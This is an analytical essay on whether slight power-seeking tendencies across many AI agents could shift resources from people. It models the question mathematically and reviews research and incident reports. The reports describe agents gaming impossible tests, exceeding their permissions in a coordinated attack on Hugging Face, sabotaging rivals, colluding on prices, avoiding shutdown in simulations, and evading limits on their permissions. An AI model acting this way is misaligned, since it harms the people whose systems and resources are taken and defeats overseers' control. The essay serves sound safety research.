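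This works only if the surroundings reset as well. A stateless agent forgets everything when its task ends, but it can still leave behind lasting gains, such as a working key in a database, a program that runs indefinitely on a server or altered code in a repository. Drexler's proposal addresses the collective argument only if its limits cover a service's effects as well as its memory, but many useful services, such as moving a company's records, are meant to have lasting effects.

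Commercial incentives also favour agents that remember. Ding and colleagues point out that such agents avoid repeating work, learn their users' preferences and improve with experience without retraining. A coding assistant that remembers a project's conventions for weeks is more useful than one that must relearn them every morning. OpenClaw offers lasting memory and scheduled work as standard, and the command-line agents in *Ring-0 by Default* have memory files, scheduled tasks and sessions that users can resume. Kozobarich reports that major AI companies are adding features such as memory reviews between sessions.

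Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on persistent agents and found that researchers had focused more on storing and retrieving information than on controlling it, repairing it or giving it up.

A company could let an agent keep its memory but take back its authority. Parkinson and colleagues propose a system that would lend an agent extra permissions and take them back whether or not the agent cooperated. With their example settings, permission to read something would last at most 60 minutes, and permission to change it at most 20. The agent could still remember what it had read, so the system would keep treating the session as exposed to private data. The guarantee that permissions end covers only access that passes through the system, so an agent could get around it by using a tool with its own stored credential.

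## How resources held by AI agents could grow on their own

An agent can use money and computing time to get more of both, but a leftover credential usually doesn't lead to more credentials. In the equation for the stock, g represents this growth.

People's holdings grow too, so AI systems gain a larger share only if their holdings grow faster. This could happen if resources held by AI systems earn a higher return, or if work and access go mainly to whoever already has the most. A slight instrumental tendency has very different effects in these two cases.

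### A small margin over a long time

Suppose people's resources grow at a rate h per year and those held by AI systems grow at h + m, where m is a constant margin. In the terms of the earlier equation, m = g − d − h. If x is the share held by AI systems, the odds x/(1 − x) are the ratio of their resources to people's. The common growth rate h cancels out of this ratio, which leaves

odds after t years = starting odds × e^(mt)

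A share of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. AI systems hold half of everything when the odds reach 1 to 1, so e^(mt) has to reach 99. That takes ln(99)/m years, or about 4.6/m. The table shows the time needed for several margins and starting shares.

| Starting share | Margin of 1% a year | Margin of 5% | Margin of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 460 years | 92 years | 23 years |
| 0.1% | 691 years | 138 years | 35 years |
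| One in a million | 1,382 years | 276 years | 69 years |

If AI systems start with a tenth of the resources, they take about 46 years longer to reach the same share at a growth margin of 5% a year, and about 12 years longer at 20%. So if slight tendencies only supply the initial holdings, weakening them delays the result but doesn't prevent it. If the tendencies produce the margin itself, weakening them matters far more, because cutting the margin to a tenth makes the growth in share take ten times as long. At a margin of 0.05% a year, AI systems would need about 9,200 years to go from holding 1% of resources to holding half.

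The share also stops growing when the margin disappears. A 20% margin that lasts five years raises a 1% share to 2.7%. If the margin instead starts at 20% and halves every five years, the odds multiply by only 4.2 over all future time, and the share never passes 4.1%. With a starting margin of 10%, it never passes 2.1%. In this case a weaker tendency does lead to a smaller final share, so the outcome depends heavily on whether anything sustains the margin.

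### What could sustain or remove the margin

Economists have long argued that markets select for whatever grows. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so the cars still moving later are all on that road, although none of the drivers planned it. In the same way, profitable firms survive whether or not anyone in them set out to maximize profit. AI agents that happen to keep and reinvest a little more could likewise become more common without wanting to accumulate anything. This is one way competition could favour persistence, as Großmann suggests it may.

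Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, worked out when such selection succeeds. In their model, traders' long-run prospects depend on their patience and the accuracy of their beliefs. Anyone who does worse on the two combined ends up with a vanishing share of the wealth, however small the difference. Suppose two traders have equally accurate beliefs, but one values next year's consumption at 96% of this year's and the other at 95%. With logarithmic utility, a standard assumption, the more patient trader's wealth grows about 1% a year faster than the other's, and takes roughly 440 years to go from 1% of the total to half.

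The result requires complete markets, in which people can trade a claim on every possible event, and total resources that stay within fixed bounds. Without complete markets, Blume and Easley found examples in which traders with worse beliefs survive or even dominate. The traders in their model also keep their profits and decide how much to reinvest, which few AI agents do.

An owner who withdraws an agent's profits can eliminate its growth advantage over human investors. If an agent earns 12% a year on its funds and its owner takes out half the profits, the funds grow by 6% a year. A person who earns 7% and reinvests all of it grows their funds faster.

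Diminishing returns have a similar effect. Suppose four times as much computing time earns an agent only twice as much. Its holdings then grow in proportion to the square of time, and any steady percentage growth in people's holdings will eventually outpace them. Competition may have this effect sooner, because if agents earn more by using a faster new model, rivals and people can buy the same model. The extra return then passes to customers as lower prices or to developers as fees.

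Selection may also work against the tendency to keep resources. Customers pay for finished jobs, and an agent costs more if it runs idle processes or buys computing time it doesn't need. Competition favours keeping resources only where this makes the agent cheaper to run or better at its work. Keeping spare access might help if it saves a request next time, but leaving a forgotten process running almost certainly would not.

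### When work goes to whoever already has the most

Preferential attachment is a process in which new links, tasks or resources go to holders in proportion to what they already have. Simon (1955) proposed an early version in *On a class of skew distribution functions* to explain why a few words in any text occur very often and most occur rarely. In this model, a text grows one word at a time. The next word is new with a fixed probability *a*. Otherwise it repeats an earlier word, and a word that has appeared twice as often as another is twice as likely to be repeated.

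The number of words that occur k times then falls roughly as k to the power −(1 + 1/(1 − a)). In *World-Wide Web scaling exponent from Simon's 1955 model*, Bornholdt and Ebel applied the process to web pages, with links in place of repeated words, and obtained an exponent of 2.1, which agrees with measurements of the web. With that exponent, pages with twice as many links are about a quarter as common.

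*Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*, by Barabási and Albert, presents a better-known model in which a network grows one member at a time. Each newcomer links to a few existing members, and is more likely to choose those with more links, in proportion to the number they already have. Early members stay ahead, and however long the network grows, one that joined at step 5 has on average 4.4 times as many links as one that joined at step 95. Highly connected members became extremely rare when Barabási and Albert let newcomers choose at random instead. When they kept the preference but stopped adding members, every member ended up connected to every other.

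An early member can stay ahead of later ones while its share of the total shrinks. In this model, the member that joined at step 5 has about 1% of all connections at step 500 and 0.1% at step 50,000, because newcomers keep arriving. A large population of agents could therefore have obvious leaders, none of which controls much of the total resources.

Lasting shares are easier to study when the number of competitors is fixed, as in a Pólya urn. The urn starts with, say, one red ball and one blue one. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour. After many draws, the share of red balls settles near a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The first few draws largely determine that value.

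Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, analysed reinforcement that is stronger or weaker than this. In the table, two competitors start level, and each one's chance of getting the next job depends on how many it has already done. In the last column, one competitor is slightly better, so the ratio of its chance to its rival's is 5% higher than past jobs alone would make it.

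| The chance of the next job rises with | Two equal competitors | One is 5% more attractive |
|---|---|---|
| The square root of past jobs | Each ends with half | It ends with 52.4% |
| Past jobs to the power 0.9 | Each ends with half | It ends with 62% |
| Past jobs | Lasting shares that depend on early luck | Its share approaches 100% |
| The square of past jobs | Either one gets nearly everything | Either can still get nearly everything |

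Research on networks found the same threshold. In *Connectivity of Growing Random Networks*, one member ends up linked to nearly all the others if newcomers' preference for a member rises faster than in proportion to the number of links it already has. *Organization of Growing Random Networks* adds that if this preference rises faster than the square of that number, the first member has some chance of connecting to every later one.

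In the third row, a competitor with a tiny advantage eventually takes the whole market, but extremely slowly. The eventual takeover seems to strongly support the collective argument. However, by the time the weaker competitor has done a million jobs, a 5% advantage typically produces a lead of only about two to one, apart from the effects of early luck. The weaker competitor would have to do about ten billion billion jobs before the lead reached nine to one.

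Proportional reinforcement with a slight advantage is close to the constant margin described above. If the number of jobs doubles every year, people's total grows at about 69% a year, compounded continuously. AI providers that start small and are 5% more attractive grow at a rate 5% higher, which gives them a margin of about 3.5 percentage points a year. They would take about 130 years to go from 1% of the work to half.

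### Concentration is not a shift from people

These models usually describe competition between individuals, but a job that one AI agent takes from another adds nothing to the net shift from people to AI systems. To model competition between the two groups, let red balls stand for jobs done by AI systems and blue balls for jobs done by people. If a plain Pólya urn starts with 1 red ball and 99 blue ones, the expected share of red balls stays at 1%, and the chance that the actual share ends above one half is about 1 in 10^30. Proportional reinforcement magnifies early luck but doesn't favour AI systems, so their expected share grows only if they also have some advantage.

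When reinforcement is stronger than proportional, newcomers such as AI providers face a greater disadvantage, because people start with longer records. Gottfried and Grosskinsky's results imply that, when the initial numbers are large and attraction rises with the square of past jobs, AI providers with a 1% share would have to be more than 99 times as attractive per job to take over. If attraction rises with past jobs to the power 1.1, they would have to be about 58% more attractive. Reinforcement strong enough to produce a near-monopoly would therefore at first protect the incumbents, most of whom are people.

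*The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) discusses an example with a less extreme outcome. Each new customer asks three earlier customers which of two options they chose, then picks the majority's choice with a fixed probability and the other option otherwise. If that probability is below 5/6, the market always returns to an even split. If it is 90%, one option settles at about 85% of the market and the other at about 15%. If AI providers began with 1% of a large market like this, their share would rise to about 15% and stay there.

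AI agents' combined share of the work depends on customers treating AI providers as alike. If customers judge each agent separately, reinforcement mostly shifts work from one agent to another. *Tails of explosive birth processes and applications to non-linear Pólya urns* (2024) shows that when very many competitors start out equal and reinforcement is proportional, none gains a significant share. Among a million such agents, the luckiest would end up with about 14 millionths of the work. But reputation is more likely to attach to a model or a product, and there are far fewer of those.

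### A good record brings more work

*Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed*, a 2025 paper on future labour markets, suggests how AI systems might get an advantage from reputation. In its model, clients pay more to agents with better records, and more jobs produce more reviews. An operator can copy an AI agent to work on many jobs at once, limited mainly by the cost of computing, while a person has to build a record roughly one job at a time. If clients count reviews without asking how long they took to collect, copying would give AI systems a lead in reputation even if their work is no better.

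Experiments with simulated markets give only partial support to the idea that AI agents' resources could grow on their own. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), AI assistants chose between businesses on behalf of customers. They accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never took the third. Response speed mattered far more than quality or price. A business's gains could still compound if it spent its profits on faster responses and so won more customers, but a long record of good work would not help much.

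*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated 16 rounds of trading in markets where sellers know better than buyers what service the buyer needs. When the experimenters gave sellers a preference for efficiency, reputation reduced overcharging and inadequate service but led them to sell more unnecessary service. Repeated dealings did little to restrain dishonest sellers because the AI buyers failed to punish them, so a good reputation is worth less in such a market than theory predicts.

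*Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) tested preferential attachment in networks of 100 agents. The agents answered questions or debated, and each decided how much weight to give its connections with others. Types of agent that were already prominent attracted more connections. The stronger models often became central, but with some assigned roles the weaker ones did.

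The rich-get-richer effect came partly from the design, because a central program chose which agents met and picked the prominent type more often. The agents' own choices also influenced the outcome. The mathematical model that Zhang and Krishnamurthy use has a single stable outcome, which the network approaches whatever happens early on. That makes it more like the top rows of the urn table than a race in which early luck lasts.

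Existing reputation systems for AI agents work poorly. ERC-8004 is a set of public blockchain registries where anyone can register an agent and clients can leave feedback. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 170,000 registered agents on three blockchains by May 2026. Only 3% to 15% of them, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file and a working service. Faking or ruining a reputation cost a median of under six cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two.

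On Base, about 91% of reviewers appeared to belong to groups of accounts under common control. When Xiong and colleagues removed those reviewers' feedback, 87% of the rated agents had no feedback left. A false record could bring in as much work as a true one if clients believed it. But if clients learn that records are easy to fake, they will stop relying on them, and a good record will do less to help an agent's resources compound.

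A good record might also bring an agent wider permissions. The lending system that Parkinson and colleagues propose, for example, can suggest that an owner make extra authority permanent if the agent keeps needing it for legitimate work. The owner has to approve the change, and repeated requests become more expensive. An agent that habitually asked for slightly too much could still end up with a larger permanent allowance, particularly if its owner approved requests as readily as most users of coding agents do.

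### Profits buy computing time

The most important case would be an agent that earns money, spends it on computing time and uses that time to earn more. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes agents that would do this without a human sponsor, paying their own running costs out of revenue and hiring other agents to help them. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes smaller exchanges, such as one agent paying another for the time and energy to do a task on its behalf. Both papers describe designs and don't show that agents can make a profit this way.

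The best data on agents' payments come from x402, a protocol that lets software pay for each request it makes, usually with a digital token worth a dollar. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined 280 days of x402 payments on the Base blockchain, up to June 2026. There were 136.7 million payments, worth $44.1 million in total. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one party has nearly everything, was above 0.98 for both payers and recipients.

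Most of these payments went from accounts to themselves or to related accounts, although the pattern looks like extreme preferential attachment. About 21% of the payments were fictitious, and another 64% stayed within a group of linked accounts. Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861, or about $670 a day, to a service they could name, but independent trade could be as high as $20.3 million. Only 249 of the 811 recipients in the main catalogue of services had ever earned at least $10.

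Agents that trade with their own funds have handled larger sums. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) studied 11 such funds on the Solana blockchain, which got most of their money from people buying a token associated with the agent. (Yu and Sui work for Pantera Capital, which invests in cryptocurrency.) The funds had more than $30 million in paper gains, while their token holders had lost $191.7 million overall.

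The top 1% of token-holding accounts made $1.81 billion, far more than the agents' funds did, so most of the money moved from some investors to others rather than from people to AI agents. It is also unclear how much of the trading the agents did, because public records show each trade but not whether a person approved it. The developers of one leading framework told Yu and colleagues that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight. The study ended in November 2025, so today's models may trade better.

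In a controlled simulation, AI agents used more energy than they earned. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) placed six identical agents in each of 24 small worlds for up to 25 days. Each agent started with 38 units of energy, used 3 a day to stay active and 0.08 for each call to its language model, and could earn 14 to 34 by solving a hacking puzzle. In the 12 main worlds, the agents earned a total of 944 units but used about 1,470 on model calls alone.

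Inequality among the agents grew even though their combined resources shrank. In half of these worlds, the agents elected one of their number to hand out the puzzles. In the other half, the elected agent had a title but no power. Elected agents with real power gave themselves more of the work, and the Gini coefficient for energy was 0.15 higher in their worlds than in the others. Zhang and Shang chose the prices and rewards, so the losses are weak evidence about real businesses, but the example shows that concentration can be a misleading sign of growth.

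*Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena* (2026) describes a competition with 22 places in which the four leading agents held about half of all points. Equal shares would have given them 18%. Their share hardly changed across three snapshots in October 2026, so there was no visible compounding, but the snapshots covered less than three days. The arena's taxes and refunds may also have held the leaders back, since points were spread less unequally (a Gini coefficient of 0.58) than a cruder count of activity (0.75). People who run markets for agents can adopt similar rules.

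If agents start to make steady profits, the returns will probably go to a small number of owners. According to *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026), ten accounts owned 51.4% of the first 10,000 agents in the ERC-8004 registry. Xiong and colleagues found similar concentration on Base but not on BNB Smart Chain, where the top 1% of accounts owned only 12% of agents. Owners reduce the agents' growth if they take the profits, as in the example of the fund that grew by 6%, but not if they reinvest everything. Whether the reinvested funds count as the agents' or the owners' depends on who decides how to use them.

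### Data from past jobs

An agent that does more jobs also produces more records of what worked, and training on those records could improve later agents. This loop could favour AI systems over people, because training can pass a lesson to every copy of a model at once, whereas each person has to learn it separately.

But agents rarely control the loop. The developer decides whether to train on the records, and every customer of the improved model benefits, including rivals of the agent that produced the records. Agents could read their old notes themselves, but most of those in the AI Village did not. Additional data also tend to help less as they accumulate, since a model learns little from the thousandth record of a routine database job. These diminishing returns would put this loop among the weaker kinds of reinforcement in the urn table, where a slight advantage leads to a slightly larger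 share. There is little direct evidence either way from deployed agents.

### Losing it all at once

People can undo years of steady percentage growth with one large revocation. With a 20% margin, the odds multiply by 7.4 in ten years. If people then revoke 90% of what AI systems hold, the odds fall to a tenth of that level, which is below where they started. One such revocation per decade would keep the share shrinking. At a 5% margin, a single revocation of that size cancels 46 years of growth.

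A provider can withdraw accounts, permissions and rented computing time from many agents at once, so a sudden, large loss of these resources is plausible. Because most agents rely on a few families of models, one developer's decision could affect a large share of the resources that agents hold. Digital money is harder to recover if copies of its key exist in several places, and nobody can take back what an agent has already spent.

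Partial revocation can fail even when it is regular. Suppose a company revokes half of its agents' holdings every five years, but between cuts those holdings grow 20% a year faster than everyone else's, compounded continuously. Each cut halves the ratio of the agents' holdings to everyone else's, but five years of growth multiply it by 2.7, so the agents' share still rises. To stop this, the cuts have to remove holdings at an average rate at least equal to that growth advantage. A company needs to know how fast its agents' holdings are growing to choose that rate, and studies of agents' earnings have so far mostly struggled to establish whether the money was real.

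## What happens when many agents with the same tendency meet

The equation for the stock adds up agents' gains as if each worked alone. Agents that share a server, a market or a queue affect one another's gains, so the real total can be smaller or larger than the sum.

Even if agents never meet, their combined effect depends on whether their errors tend in the same direction. Suppose each of a million agents randomly takes either one unit too much or one unit too little. Most of these errors cancel, leaving a total that is typically about 1,000 units from zero, because the total of independent errors grows only with the square root of the number of agents. The effect of a shared tendency grows in proportion to the number of agents. If each agent takes an extra thousandth of a unit on average, a million agents take an extra 1,000 units, about as much as the total from random errors. A hundred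 million agents take an extra 100,000 units, ten times the total from random errors.

Agents can also err together on one occasion and the other way on the next. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give the variance of the average error as

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

where N is the number of agents, σ² is the variance of one agent's error, and ρ is the average correlation between two agents' errors. The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second doesn't. With a correlation of just 0.01, the million agents' total would typically be about 100,000 units from zero instead of 1,000.

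Ross and colleagues gave 64 trading scenarios to seven language models. They found that averaging over any number of such models would still leave about half the variance of a single model. More capable models had more strongly correlated errors, while sharing a developer made no significant difference. So if a million similar agents all overreach on the same day, that is closer to one observation than to a million, and it is weak evidence of a lasting tendency to overreach.

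### Three agents on one server

Adding up individual gains overstates collective power when agents are rivals, because what one agent gains another loses. In an August 2026 experiment, Anthropic assigned three copies of the same Claude model to one server without telling them about one another. Each copy had to rewrite the server's Python program in a different language. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, for four hours each time.

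All the models quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage their work. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one agent locked the others out or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some runs one agent first won by force and only later reversed what it had done.

Counting each time an agent seized access would show many gains. But AI agents controlled the server at both the start and the end, so there was no net shift in access from people to AI systems.

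The agents' users could still lose out, because at most one of them could get the language they had asked for. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest for the best-performing version of the program, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. That moved a decision from people to agents, even though no agent took access from a person. In many other truces, the agents asked a human to step in, which returned the decision to people.

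Rivalry can also strengthen the tendency. Most of these agents responded to competition by taking control they would otherwise have had no use for, whereas Bostrom thought that agents facing competitors of similar power might not find it worthwhile to acquire more. A behaviour Anthropic had seen in real use inspired the experiment, but Anthropic designed the tasks to be incompatible, so the results don't show how often such conflicts arise.

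### When everyone wants the same thing

Agents can also get in one another's way without hostility. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of many AI assistants that share an online service with a limit on requests. Each can hold back or take as much as possible for its own user, and if too many don't hold back, the service slows down for everyone.

Anthropic saw an extreme case when it asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. The agents had no way to coordinate, and each began asking many times a second whether its job could go through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, so adding up what the agents tried to get would overstate what they got by a factor of thousands.

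Crowding limits the agents' total, but it can still shift resources away from people who use the same queue. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a day and picks them at random, and that people and agents each send 1,000. Each group gets 500 through. If the agents then send ten times as many, they get about 909 through and people get 91. Most of the agents' extra requests fail, but people's share still falls from 50% to 9%. A slight tendency has a slight effect. If the agents send 5% more requests than they need, people's share falls to 48.8%. A separate quota for people would prevent both losses.

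Agents crowd one another partly because they think of the same things. When 30 agents built on one model started work on a game at the same time, 18 of them chose the same name for their branch (a separate line of work in a shared code store). In another of Anthropic's experiments, a group of agents had to create something impressive, and more than half chose one of two kinds of project, although they could have talked to each other and divided up the work.

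In experiments reported in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), language models did far better than people when the aim was to choose the same action as others, but far worse when the aim was to choose a different one. Models may therefore keep choosing the same action as each other even when each would gain by choosing a different one.

How long agents keep crowding onto the same choice depends on the consequences. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a freight market in which language models chose carriers. The models agreed extremely closely on the first day, but prices, capacity and ratings then responded to their choices, and the market's rules determined whether the agreement persisted. Anthropic also expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude models.

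Agents that act alike can even lose resources. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues found that prices followed an asset's true value more closely as AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But when every AI trader read the same false claim that the asset was overvalued by 25% to 30%, the pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Traders who all sell too cheaply would lose money to anyone who bought from them.

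### Rivals that stop competing

Similar agents may also find it easy to cooperate, and then their gains no longer cancel out. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a Bertrand game, in which sellers offer the same product and compete only on price. Each agent paid the same wholesale price and aimed to maximize its own profit. In theory, such sellers undercut one another until they make almost no profit.

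When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without a direct channel, they still colluded by matching one another's prices to the penny on a public list. If the wholesale price is 10 and the sellers agree on 12, every sale moves 2 from a customer to a seller. Because the customers are outside the group, the agents gain as a group and not just at one another's expense.

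The experiment shows that similar agents can act as a group without an elaborate plan or even a conversation. But profit was the agents' assigned goal, so the result isn't evidence that they tend to seek resources for their own sake. In a real market, the profits would also go to the businesses that ran the agents.

### What agents gain by pooling

A group can also achieve more than its members would separately, in which case adding up their individual gains underestimates the group's gain. Anthropic tested this by asking 45 agents with a shared forum to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The group running Mythos Preview found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write, while independent agents found 21 flaws and processed 6.5 million tokens.

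The group found three times as many flaws per token as the independent agents, but about half of its finds were in parts of the projects where the independent agents had not been told to look. Within the core code, the two methods found similar numbers of flaws per token. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so cooperation mainly changed which flaws the agents found. The cooperating agents also built themselves tools and specialized, which Anthropic expects to matter more in future.

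Agents often did worse together when they depended on one another's work. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts given to all four agents favoured the wrong option, while the facts given to only one agent each favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, and groups of other models in 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

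Groups of up to 80 agents also struggled to build a game together. The older models made many conflicting changes that never became part of the program. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided such conflicts mostly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 shared code and still got most of its changes accepted. The games were poor whichever model made them.

Whether agents fight or cooperate probably depends in part on what they are trying to get. Only one agent can decide which language a server uses, but any number of agents can use the same discovery, and the finder loses almost nothing by sharing it. Agents should therefore find it easiest to pool knowledge and copies of access keys. Agents pooled both on a large scale in July 2026.

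### The Hugging Face incident

That month, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, intending to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), many of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. While doing so, some noticed traces of other agents in an internal system they all used, and one left a message there asking for help.

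Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. Over the next few days, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents that had already been on the message board for a while, more than 90% took part.

METR believes that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have made the group's progress alone. For example, an agent stops running when it submits its work, so it can't observe how OpenAI scores that work. The group learned a little about the scoring because some members passed on information at the risk of failing their own tasks. METR saw no sign that agents tried to benefit from the group's work without contributing.

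The agents' willingness to take such risks fits poorly with a drive for self-preservation. Some had little time left or believed they had already ruined their chances, so they may have felt they had little to lose. One agent still had a very large budget and worried that an experiment wasn't worth ending its run for. Other agents persuaded it to agree, and it reasoned that its chances might already be close to zero.

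METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. By this classification, 97 were interested in information about the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 21 in helping other agents, while 66 had a wider interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. The main motive was to understand the scorer in about 60% of cases and to find solutions or records in about 30%. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail, and warns that the AI agents it used for the analysis were often unreliable.

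In all three accounts, the agents wanted to pass a test, but Hugging Face and OpenAI describe the motive somewhat differently. *Deviant Machines* (2026) reports that Hugging Face thought the agents wanted reference solutions they believed it was hosting. OpenAI found that most already had the correct answer but wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it.

The incident is strong evidence that agents can join together without being told to, but weak evidence that they seek power. Credentials and control of servers are clear instrumental goals, but these agents pursued them to get a test score and had no evident plan to use them for anything else. Activity on Hugging Face's systems dropped when the agents found nothing useful about the scorer, which suggests that the access had little other value to them. But a large share of the agents had also stopped running by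 then, for reasons METR could not determine, so we can't tell whether they would have kept the access after passing the test.

Unlike the fight over the server, this attack took access from people. The agents held that access for about three days, from 10 July, when an agent posted the first working credentials, to 13 July, when Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out.

The incident also shows how a group can make an uncommon behaviour matter. If OpenAI ran at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% of them were on the message board. Without contact, each of those agents would have faced its impossible task alone, but they could find one another and so formed a group of hundreds. The agents' combined effect therefore depended less on how the average agent behaved than on whether the unusual ones could meet.

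The individual agents showed much more than a slight tendency, though. They were taking a hacking test with some safety filters switched off, and about 95% of those in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Most recognized that the attack was outside their task and carried on, although a few refused. The incident is therefore weak evidence of what agents with only a slight tendency would do in an ordinary office.

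Other researchers have reproduced parts of it. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), agents that couldn't finish a task again asked for help on a channel they hadn't been assigned. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) found that agents contacted others much more often when their instructions said they had been trained to collaborate. It calls this crude evidence that training agents to work together could also make them cooperate in unwanted ways. If so, developers could see more groups of this kind without any individual agent becoming more inclined to seek power.

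### How organized was the group?

METR describes agents that handed out work, set up shared rules and passed their notes to successors. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) compares this with how people behave in disasters, when strangers gather on whatever channel still works, improvise roles and make some sacrifices to help one another. Simon, who works in security at Microsoft and used to study emergency communication, finds temporary delegation in the record but no stable ranks, enforceable commands or control over resources.

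The agents also worked hard together and were still wrong. Hundreds of them spent days trying to get past a check that OpenAI was not running, when they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

A separate incident gives further reason to doubt that agents gain much by cooperating. Starting in May 2026, OpenAI agents doing timed research on the web made about 17,000 edits to a disused German-language programming wiki, where they shared answers and techniques. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) reconstructed 510 groups of these agents and found no robust link between how much a group coordinated and how much progress it made. But the surviving record is incomplete, and too few agents can be shown to have received an answer for the study to rule out a substantial benefit.

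### Communities of agents that value power

These incidents involved agents with particular tasks. Simulations let researchers change what the agents value while keeping everything else the same. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed 25 GPT-4o agents in a small community with three factories. Each agent chose where to work every day, and the workers at a factory shared its output. Agents could also give resources away, attack one another or recruit new members, and they died if they ran out of resources.

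The researchers used prompts to strengthen or weaken one of ten values from a standard psychological theory. When all the agents put more weight on power, the population stayed lower than it otherwise would have been. A score for cooperation minus betrayal fell from 0.9 to 0.7, but output per agent rose. Betrayal and deception were strongly correlated with the emphasis on power (0.87 each). Cooperation was also correlated with it, though less strongly (0.67), perhaps because agents need allies to win a fight.

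A shared wish for power therefore seems to have produced mostly rivalry and left the community smaller. That counts against simply adding up the agents' ambitions to estimate their collective power. Making power less valuable didn't make the community safe either, because the community then collapsed more easily.

The effect also did not grow in proportion to the number of agents that had the value. The average population changed abruptly when about 75% of agents valued power. For a lack of benevolence, the threshold was about 25%. If real groups have thresholds like these, a tendency could spread through much of a population with little visible effect and then make a large difference.

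Zhang and colleagues caution that the exact thresholds depend on the model, and that they designed the community as a stress test with scarce resources and no institutions. The agents got their values from prompts, which produce only temporary leanings, and another language model identified the betrayals and deceptions. The study varied how many agents had a value rather than giving all of them a very weak version of it. The community contained no people, so the study can't show resources shifting from people to AI systems.

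### The same model in different company

Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* describes five larger simulated worlds that ran for 15 days and differed only in the underlying model. Each world had ten agents, and all five used the same set of roles and the same rules, which forbade theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. Agents had to earn energy to survive, and could also die if a council voted to remove them.

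| Model in the world | Recorded crimes | What happened to the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten survived |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2 | All died within seven days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | All died after about four days |
| A mixture of models | 352 | Seven died |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crimes were still rising at the end |

The number of crimes is a poor guide to how much the agents gained. Stealing energy from another agent transfers it without adding to the total, and the Grok world ended with no agents left. The GPT-5 Mini agents broke almost no rules but failed to do what they needed to survive, which is hard to reconcile with a strong general tendency towards self-preservation.

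The mixed world is the most relevant to slight tendencies. Claude agents committed no crimes when they lived only with each other, but committed some when they lived alongside other models. *Emergence World* (2026), a paper on the same platform, concludes that an agent's alignment depends partly on the population around it. Shutdown avoidance also rose when a second model was present, so rates measured on each model separately may not hold when models interact.

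These results are only suggestive. Emergence AI ran each world several times and reports a consistent overall pattern, but its figures come from one run that it chose as representative. It gave agents explicit tools for intimidation and arson, and most office software has no such tools. It doesn't present the results as causal claims about the models. Each world also had only ten agents, so one aggressive agent could change the outcome for everyone.

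### Whether groups select for ambition

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson argues that a group of AI agents acting without permission will tend to be more ambitious than the agents that formed it. Anderson is a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, which studies how AI systems interact.

Anderson argues that an agent with an ambitious goal has more reason to recruit others, because it needs more computing time, skill and access than it has. Once a group exists, its members may occasionally pick up new goals, and the goals that call for more influence may spread furthest. People also shut some groups down, and the survivors will tend to be those that are hardest to notice and quickest to re-form. Anderson concludes that surviving groups will be more persistent "and thus more ambitious".

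Suppose 1% of agents have an ambitious goal and are ten times as likely as the others to start a group. About 9% of new groups would then have an ambitious founder. If the agents in those groups adopted their founders' goals and went on to found groups in the same way, about half of the next generation of groups would be ambitious. If ambitious agents were only 5% more likely than the others to start a group, reaching half would take 95 generations. A small advantage can therefore become decisive, but only if groups keep passing on their founders' goals for long enough.

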